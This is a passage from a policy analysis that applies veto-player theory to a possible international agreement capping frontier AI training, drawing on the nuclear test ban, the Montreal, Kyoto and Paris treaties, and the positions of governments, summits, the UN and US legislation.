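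Ganghof also doubts that preferences stay fixed long enough for a count of veto players to predict policy. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand cut theirs about as much as Margaret Thatcher's government did in Britain. Tsebelis took this as evidence that governments with few veto players adapt quickly. Ganghof replies that left-wing parties had no reason to want lower taxes for the rich unless their beliefs about what tax rates could achieve had changed, and that the other veto players had probably changed their minds at the same time. Australia had an extra veto player, its Senate, and cut taxes anyway. A serious AI accident might have the same effect, moving every government and legislature in the same direction within months, which a count of vetoes made beforehand would not predict.

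Because there are almost no good measures of what veto players want, Ganghof concludes that the theory may be better understood as a framework for thinking than as something a test could disprove. The trade study has this problem because Henisz's index measures whether a legislature could block the government, but not what its members think about trade. Mansfield and colleagues chose the index because detailed information on trade politics does not exist for many countries.

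Random errors in a measure like Henisz's usually make a real effect look smaller and rarely create one from nothing. A clear result from a crude index is therefore some evidence for the theory, but only if the errors are random. The estimates drop under fixed effects, which suggests that the index partly picks up lasting differences between countries.

A better reply is to look at cases where nobody can dispute who holds a veto. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) assembled about 5,600 government reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. When they counted every governing party as a veto player, as Tsebelis does, they found no support for the theory. But among coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left, and so needed every party's consent, those whose parties stood further apart passed fewer reforms.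 The theory thus did best where the researchers could be most certain about the veto players. Only a minority of the treaties studied here offer that certainty, however, and Angelova and colleagues note that another study found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 labour conventions by 17 industrialised democracies.

### The test ban and its 44 required signatories

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists its veto players in an annex, which names 44 states that took part in the final stage of the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, however many other states join.

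States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996 by refusing to accept it. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. In *30 years later* (2026), Xanthe Hall of IPPNW, an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending to several years of negotiation. The vote overcame India's veto on the text, but India kept a veto on the treaty taking effect because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify it first.

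The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list ratify it. Russia, China and Britain were unwilling to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, so they insisted on a list that included all three. Each wanted a guarantee that its rivals would be bound, but the rule also gave every listed state a veto. Even if each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is only about 10%.

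Eight of the 44 have never ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, so nine are now missing. In August 2026 the European Union again urged the missing states to ratify without preconditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

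The United States' international veto resulted from a domestic one. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required 67 votes in favour. Such a rejection can't happen in the model of Mansfield and colleagues, but real governments sometimes misjudge whether an agreement will be ratified, or go ahead with it for other reasons.

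Once several required states refuse to ratify the nuclear test-ban treaty, refusing becomes easier for the others. A ninth holdout does not change whether the treaty is in force, so it receives little of the blame. RIA Novosti's *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called the treaty's prospects hazy and cited the position of several countries, including the United States. Russia had withdrawn its own ratification less than three years earlier.

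Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the test ban treaty is not in force. The United States has kept to a moratorium since 1992. Hall notes that China ended its tests in 1996, that India and Pakistan each carried out a short series in 1998, and that North Korea has not tested since 2017. An international network already monitors for explosions. Judged by states' behaviour, the test ban has done better than many treaties in force.

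The missing ratifications still weaken the test ban treaty. Its members cannot demand an on-site inspection until it takes effect, and a voluntary moratorium is easier to abandon than a treaty. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). President Trump also accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny, and the treaty's members cannot send inspectors to settle the accusation.

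### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Three environmental treaties set a threshold for entry into force instead of listing particular states that had to ratify. Any group of states could meet the threshold if it was large enough and accounted for a large enough share of the problem.

| Treaty | What entry into force required | Time from adoption | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | 15 months | No single country |
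| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years, 2 months | No single country at first; Russia after the US left |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 ratifications, covering 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | Under 11 months | No single country |
| Test-ban treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the 44 |

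The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States was the largest user, with roughly 30% of world consumption, so even without it the other countries could in principle have reached the two thirds of consumption needed for the treaty to take effect. They did not need to, because the United States was one of the treaty's main backers. The protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, so refusing to join meant losing that trade. Bellelli and colleagues cite an estimate that ratification by some countries encouraged others to ratify and sped up the process by about 12%, or 208 days, with trade ties as the most important reason. The members have since tightened the protocol's limits many times.

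The Kyoto Protocol shows how a ratification threshold can create a veto that did not exist at the start. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced 36.1% and Russia 17.4%, so either one could have stayed out if all the others ratified. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%. Without Russia, they accounted for only 46.5%, so Russia's ratification became indispensable.

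Australia, with 2.1%, also refused, so no more than another 6.8% could stay out. That made Japan, with 8.5%, and Germany, with 7.4%, pivotal too, but both ratified in 2002. The decision then rested with Russia alone for more than two years.

Russia held out for concessions before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, even though it stood to gain from the agreement. Its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so its target would cost it little, and it could expect to sell its spare allowances. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia's veto power delayed and weakened the agreement but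 did not prevent it.

In July 1997, before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate, so the Senate's opposition blocked ratification without a formal rejection.

The negotiators in Paris in 2015 took account of that history. Each country sets its own target, and the agreement does not legally require it to meet that target. On the last day, American officials noticed that a sentence on developed countries' emission targets said "shall", which would have created such a requirement and probably meant a Senate vote. The organisers changed it to "should". President Obama then brought the United States into the agreement by executive action in September 2016, on the same day that China joined,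 and it took effect two months later. By the official shares, the two countries accounted for about 38% of world emissions. Other countries could have reached the 55% needed for the agreement to take effect without them, but only if almost every other large emitter had joined.

The Paris Agreement's weak text let it take effect quickly but also made it easy to leave. The United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. The agreement has survived because, under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally end when its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect.

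Bellelli and colleagues report some evidence that participation thresholds help treaties attract members. One study of 55 environmental agreements found more ratifications where the text set such a threshold and precise targets, probably because a government can commit knowing that it won't be bound until enough others have joined. The test ban's founders wanted the same assurance, but they required every rival to ratify when a large share might have been enough.

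### What carries over to AI

The numbers from trade agreements do not apply directly to frontier AI. When two countries fail to agree on tariffs, they lose one deal and other pairs go ahead with theirs, so researchers can observe hundreds of successes and failures. A limit on frontier AI would be one agreement, or a handful, and a failure between the leading countries would leave the others with little reason to continue. The link between vetoes and depth probably does apply. If domestic vetoes hinder a customs union more than a modest tariff deal, they are likely to be a serious obstacle to a cap that would stop a country's richest companies from building their next product. The alliance result is also discouraging, since the United States and China are rivals.

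Environmental treaties resemble an AI agreement more closely, because countries that stay out still benefit from other countries' restraint. Few of them affect military power, though, and a government that bans a refrigerant need not fear losing a war as a result. Spilker and Koubi also limit how far their results apply, because they think hard obligations deter countries from joining most when members cannot retaliate in kind against a cheat, as with pollution, and less when they can. A compute cap falls somewhere in between. If one party trained a forbidden model, its rivals could train their own, which might deter cheating but would also destroy whatever safety the cap had provided.

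The nuclear test ban is the closest of these cases in subject to an AI safety agreement, and it suggests that restraint can last for decades without a treaty in force. Two conditions made that easier than it would be for AI. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could go on maintaining its weapons without new ones, so it gave up relatively little by stopping, whereas an AI developer that stops training gives up all the gains it would have made next. Foreign instruments can also detect the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion, while a large training run is much harder to tell apart from the ordinary work of a data centre.

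The pace of AI development is another difference. The 15 months that Montreal took to enter into force would be quick for an arms control treaty but slow for AI, because the models that a limit covers may be several generations old before it takes effect. At Kyoto's pace, a cap that governments adopted in 2027 would begin to apply in 2034.

Copying the thresholds would also produce a different set of vetoes. Suppose an AI treaty required members to hold 55% of the world's AI computing power. If the United States holds roughly 75% and China roughly 15%, any threshold above 25% would give the United States a formal veto, but only a threshold above 85% would give China one. The rules would therefore allow the treaty to take effect without China, but it could still fail if American legislators refused to accept limits that China did not share. Russia, Britain and China reasoned the same way about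 India in 1996.

Negotiators would also have to choose a base year. Montreal and Kyoto measured shares in a fixed past year so that no country's weight would change during ratification. This worked because the largest polluters of 1990 were still among the largest a decade later. Computing power is growing fast, and governments and companies are building data centres in many new places, so a fixed year could soon give a veto to a country that no longer mattered much and deny one to a country that had become essential.

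## Whose consent would a frontier AI agreement need?

No treaty yet lists the states that must ratify a limit on frontier AI, so no state has a formal veto over one. Some states have a practical veto, because an agreement without them would not achieve its purpose. A state can have a formal veto without a practical one. Egypt has never built a nuclear weapon, but it can keep the nuclear test ban out of force because the treaty's annex lists it among the states that must ratify. A rough measure of a state's practical veto over an AI agreement is how long the agreement would delay the most dangerous models without that state.

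### The United States and China

American companies build the strongest models, so an agreement without the United States would delay frontier development very little. If the US joined and China did not, the delay would depend on how far behind Chinese developers are. The research institute Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

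The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results by testing individual Chinese models. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the June model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. The model's hacking skills matched those of an American model only four months older. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) may cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

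Other analysts think the gap has nearly gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes it as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the lead at around 3% in October. These comparisons of scores could be consistent with the estimates based on dates, because a 3% lead can still take months to make up. The dates matter more for an agreement, since they suggest how soon China could build a model that Americans had promised not to build.

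In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, estimate that an American pause alone might gain around six months. That may be too low. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have nothing better to copy, and catching up could take longer than today's gap suggests.

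China would probably have a practical veto even if it needed two years to catch up with the United States, because American legislators would have to accept the risk of falling behind before they knew how long China would take.

### The states that make the chips

An agreement would also need the help of states that could sell chips to countries outside it. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, is another bottleneck, and two of its three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Japan supplies much of the specialised equipment and most of the light-sensitive chemicals that advanced chip factories use.

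None of these states is close to training a frontier model. But if Taiwan sold chips to anyone who asked, a country outside the agreement could use them to move towards the frontier. MIRI's draft would put chip factories under international monitoring or shut them down, and either step needs the host government's cooperation. The chip-making states have less influence over chips that customers have already installed, and China makes some chips of its own.

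The United States has usually been able to get these states to cooperate. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment after American pressure. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some legal control over where they go.

Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside China in the usual way, because China claims it as Chinese territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. There is a precedent for working around this in nuclear monitoring. Taiwan lost its membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1970s, but the agency's inspectors have monitored its nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States. Taiwan might also resist an agreement because many people there believe that the world's dependence on TSMC helps protect them from a Chinese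 attack, and a cap that reduced demand for the company's chips could weaken that protection.

### Europe and everyone else

The UN panel estimates that all countries other than the United States and China, including those in the EU, the UK and the Gulf states, together have only about 10% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. The UK is home to Google DeepMind, a leading developer, but an American company owns it. Scher and colleagues think that if the US and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A country in that position could not undermine an agreement quickly, but it could have time to do so under the halt MIRI wants, which could last for decades.

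The number of countries whose consent matters also depends on the cap. MIRI's draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost around $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

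A strict cap needs the cooperation of far more countries than a loose one. One violation of a strict cap would not necessarily be dangerous, since by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a violation would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

### Who would join under the published proposals

MIRI's proposed agreement would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consensus. Other countries would join the agreement later, attracted by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure or pressed by sanctions. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that few governments have to agree before anything can change. They would consider adding states with specific leverage over AI development, which could include the Netherlands or Taiwan. Until then, chip-making states outside the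 council would have to accept monitoring under rules they could not veto.

Finke assumes that the 32 NATO members and China sign. That group includes the Netherlands, the UK and most of the EU, but not Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or Ireland, which hosts many large data centres. Finke chose it as a pessimistic case, to check that his proposed terms would still work if some capable countries did not join. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign.

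Scholefield and colleagues write that their conditional treaty would need the United States and China to be effective, and they name no other essential party. Developers could train models above the threshold unless auditors found an unacceptable risk, in which case governments would have to pause the model. National AI safety institutes would be the main auditors and would also set the threshold. Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, the UK and the EU have such institutes or similar bodies, so they could gain more influence than their computing power alone would give them. China had no single official institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The Chinese government would have to decide which of them could order a pause.

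The campaign group PauseAI would also begin with the United States and China, and then bring in the EU. These proposals have the same first two signatories and focus less on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, although most proposals rely on tracking chips that depend on factories there.

### Approval in Washington

No party has held two thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties. The United States can make international commitments in other ways, and each gives the veto to different people.

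| Route | Whose consent it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The President and two thirds of the Senate | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The President and a majority in both chambers | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1993 |
| Sole executive agreement | The President | Paris Agreement, 2016 |
| Ordinary statute, without an agreement | Both chambers and the President, or two thirds of both chambers | Sanders-Casar bill, proposed in 2026 |

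A congressional-executive agreement needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty but gives the House a veto. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by 61 votes to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty. Congress has also used this route for arms control, approving an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles by joint resolution in 1972. Trade deals often have special voting rules, but for most other legislation, 41 senators can block a vote by refusing to end debate.

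A president can make an agreement fastest by acting alone, but the next president can undo it just as fast. A 1961 law also bars the government from committing the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. Lawyers could argue about whether that law applies to a cap on training compute, particularly if the cap covered military models.

Even a ratified treaty would probably need an ordinary statute before the government could punish a company for breaking the cap. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, and Congress passed the law implementing it 18 months later. Because the House must pass such a statute, it has a say in almost any agreement with penalties for companies.

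### Approval in Beijing and Brussels

In China, the leaders of the Communist Party decide whether to join a treaty. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, has the constitutional power to ratify important treaties, but it does not oppose the party leadership on them. Its formal role can still give the leadership a reason to wait. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and its government has since described the treaty as awaiting the legislature's review.

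Local officials may be a bigger obstacle once China has joined, because AI companies bring investment and prestige to their areas. After Beijing launched an air pollution plan in 2013, officials in provinces such as Hebei under-reported emissions to protect local industry until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a leading AI developer could be tempted to under-report its training runs.

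The EU can join a treaty in its own right. On most subjects the Council approves the treaty by qualified majority and the European Parliament must consent, so no single government can veto it. A "mixed" agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept for themselves, and all 27 usually must ratify it under their own rules. In 2016 Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up a trade agreement between the EU and Canada because Belgium could not sign without the region's consent.

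Whether each EU member state would have to ratify an AI agreement depends largely on whether it covers military models. In September 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on behalf of its members, which did not sign separately. The EU already had its own AI law covering much of the same ground. But the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so an agreement that also limited military AI would probably need 27 national ratifications. Leaving military AI out would avoid that but would also exempt the projects that rival governments worry about most.

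### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one. The bill did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

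The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is broader than the word suggests. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Many researchers would call a system that matches human performance in this way artificial general intelligence. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

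The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would also make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. People who broke the American ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call reports that the new department would work with the State Department on the agreements.

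If international talks failed today, American companies would carry on as before. If Congress passed the bill, they would have to stop while foreign companies continued, so the US government would have a much stronger reason to want a deal. China's reason might become weaker, because it could catch up during the talks. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

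Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules (Cappelletti, 2026).

### Are companies and researchers veto players?

Companies and their employees do not sign treaties, but some analysts have treated them as veto players. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) described the American debate over military AI as a contest between the government, the managers of AI organisations and their employees. Few prominent organisations worked on autonomous weapons at the time. The government and some managers wanted to change that, but they needed employees willing to do the work.

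In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. Google announced two months later that it would not renew the contract. Belfield argued that AI specialists had this kind of influence because they were scarce, hard to replace and fairly united. He thought their influence might fade if more people trained in AI or the community became more divided.

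Employees' power over military work has since weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after the Maven protest. By July the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those contracts were not specifically for autonomous weapons, so employees might still be able to block work on such weapons.

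Employees could not block a limit on frontier AI by refusing to work, because a cap on training requires little work from them. They could obstruct military projects in 2018 because those projects needed their labour. They could impose a pause themselves by refusing to train larger models, but only if enough people refused at every leading company, in China as well as the United States. Cappelletti reports that several current employees, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. They were trying to persuade legislators, who do have a veto.

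The heads of the companies have asked for rules too. According to Cappelletti, President Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that, on the day the bill was released, technology executives also urged the United Nations to act. Congress had still done little, so the companies clearly cannot get rules just by asking for them. But that does not show whether Congress could pass strict rules against their wishes.

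Some executives have said they would accept a limit if others did. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar about slowing down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Such promises are easy to make while no agreement is in sight. Chip companies have more to lose from a cap, and Nvidia has lobbied against American limits on its exports. But Nvidia could block a treaty only by winning over the President or Congress, so counting it as a separate veto player would count the same veto twice.

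### Which of these vetoes would narrow a deal?

Most of these actors would probably not affect how strict a first cap could be, because the least willing participant sets the limit when the status quo is almost no rules.

In September 2026 the President was probably the least willing American veto player. He used his speech to the UN General Assembly to repeat his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Senate's two-thirds rule makes no difference as long as the President is more reluctant than the senator who would cast the 67th vote for a treaty. Under a more willing president, the rule could become the main obstacle, as it did for Clinton on climate. The House would rarely be the main obstacle to a treaty, since its median member is likely to be more willing than the 67th senator. In China, the legislature adds no further veto to the party leadership's.

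The need for all 27 EU member states to ratify would not matter if every one of them wanted stricter rules than Washington did. The September call by 21 leaders for mandatory testing suggests that many of them do. But a single reluctant parliament or region could block the agreement, as Wallonia nearly did with the EU's trade deal with Canada.

Adding inspections to a cap could lead more countries to veto a deal that the United States and China would both accept. Suppose the cap and the inspections are each rated for strictness from 0, the status quo, to 10. The United States wants a cap of 2 and inspections of 4, and China wants a cap of 4 and inspections of 2. Both would prefer a deal with a cap of 3 and inspections of 5 to no deal. A third government that wanted 5 on both scales would accept this deal and any other that satisfied the first two. But a government that wanted a cap of 5 and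 no inspections would reject this deal, even though it wants a stricter cap than either the United States or China. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could end up in that position, because foreign inspectors would be working inside their most valuable factories.

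## How far apart are the main governments, and what have they agreed so far?

Limits on AI, inspections and the choice of forum are separate issues. A government might accept a cap on AI training but refuse foreign inspections, or accept both only in a forum it trusts. Official statements from 2025 and 2026 roughly show where governments stand on each issue, but not the least they would accept.

| Government | Limits on development | Outside checks on developers | Who should decide |
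|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding limits | Has offered none on its own developers | Governments at home, plus direct talks with China |
| China | Wants AI "under human control" but proposes no cap | Supports risk testing and shared information, not foreign inspectors | The UN, plus talks with the US and a new organisation in Shanghai |
| European Union | Legal duties for the strongest models, no cap | The European Commission can demand access to a model | Its own law, the Council of Europe and the UN |
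| United Kingdom | Promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 but had not introduced one by the end of 2025 | A government institute tests models with the companies' agreement | Summits and small groups of allies |
| The 21 leaders who issued the September 2026 call | Mandatory testing | A possible international oversight body | New international arrangements |

The American position on limits is the clearest. President Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. That month Trump also promised the General Assembly an AI system to verify compliance with the ban on biological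 weapons, but it would be used to inspect laboratories rather than AI developers.

China's government talks about safety more readily. Its 2025 action plan on AI governance called for risk testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Chinese officials have not proposed a ceiling on training. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the same month for slower development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei's plan would have kept China behind, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit that bound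 both countries equally.

In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology. The 21 leaders, by contrast, want mandatory tests. Middle powers do not form one bloc, and some fear American export controls more than they fear frontier models.

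The United States and China are closer to each other on limits than either is to the EU, because neither offers a binding limit. They are much further apart on the forum, where China wants the UN in charge and the United States rejects that outright. Their positions on inspections are the least clear. Both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither refuses foreign inspections on principle, but neither has said whether it would let inspectors into a data centre.

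### The AI summits

At the summits, the host government drafts a declaration, consults the other governments and invites them to sign it. No government has a formal veto, because the declaration can be published without its signature. But the host usually wants the most powerful governments to sign, so they can get the text weakened beforehand.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in England. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would meet again. In Seoul the following May, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement promising to work out the level at which risks from a model would become severe. China attended but did not sign it.

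Companies made the most far-reaching promise in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold that each company sets for itself. No government can enforce this promise, and none has made a comparable one at a summit.

The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the focus from safety to access, jobs and sustainability. About 60 countries signed its statement, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A compromise can lose governments that fear regulation as well as those that find the text too vague, and making the Paris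 statement stricter to satisfy the United Kingdom would not have won over the United States.

Both returned for the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where 86 countries, including China, signed a declaration built around voluntary initiatives. Kratsios repeated there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He saw no conflict between that position and signing, and there was none, because the declaration created no duties.

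### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, unlike the summit declarations. All 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, so no single negotiating state can block it.

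The negotiators reached agreement by exempting much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet released, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model in training would normally fall under that exemption, so the convention places the fewest limits on the stage that a compute cap would regulate. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had pressed for leeway on this point.

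The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. No state had ratified it by the end of 2025, so it was not in force. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, took effect within 16 months of opening for signature. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but President Trump's hostility to international AI rules makes American ratification unlikely. If the convention took effect, it would oblige its members to protect people from harmful uses of AI by public authorities, which is worth having, but it would have little effect on the race between developers.

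### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so by consensus, so any of the 193 members could have forced a vote. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence but must not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. Governments exchange views at the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its chairs write a summary rather than a negotiated agreement.

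The Trump administration opposed even this. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly decides by majority, so it can set up a body that studies American models over US objections. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind governments, so the United States can ignore whatever the body finds.

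The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia each hold a formal veto. At the Council's session on AI in September 2026, Amodei urged governments to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then build ways to verify one another's promises, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reports of incidents.

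### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its nearly 130 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, and gave experts two years to draft a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Every party stayed in because they postponed that decision, which would have driven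 at least one of them out.

In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on the subject, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. If the talks in Geneva fail, supporters of a treaty could take a text to the Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did in 1996. The leading military powers would probably refuse to join the resulting treaty.

### The United States and China in 2026

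American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two sides then said little on the subject until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

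Trade negotiators took charge of the dialogue. According to a Fudan University analysis, their teams already met often and had a stable channel, whereas diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 talks. The analysis predicted that the new dialogue would focus more on export controls and the governance of models. This arrangement could help, since the two sides can trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips, but the next trade dispute could also halt the safety talks.

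#### New York, 20 September

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York four days before the two presidents were due to talk in Washington. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

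#### Washington, 24 September

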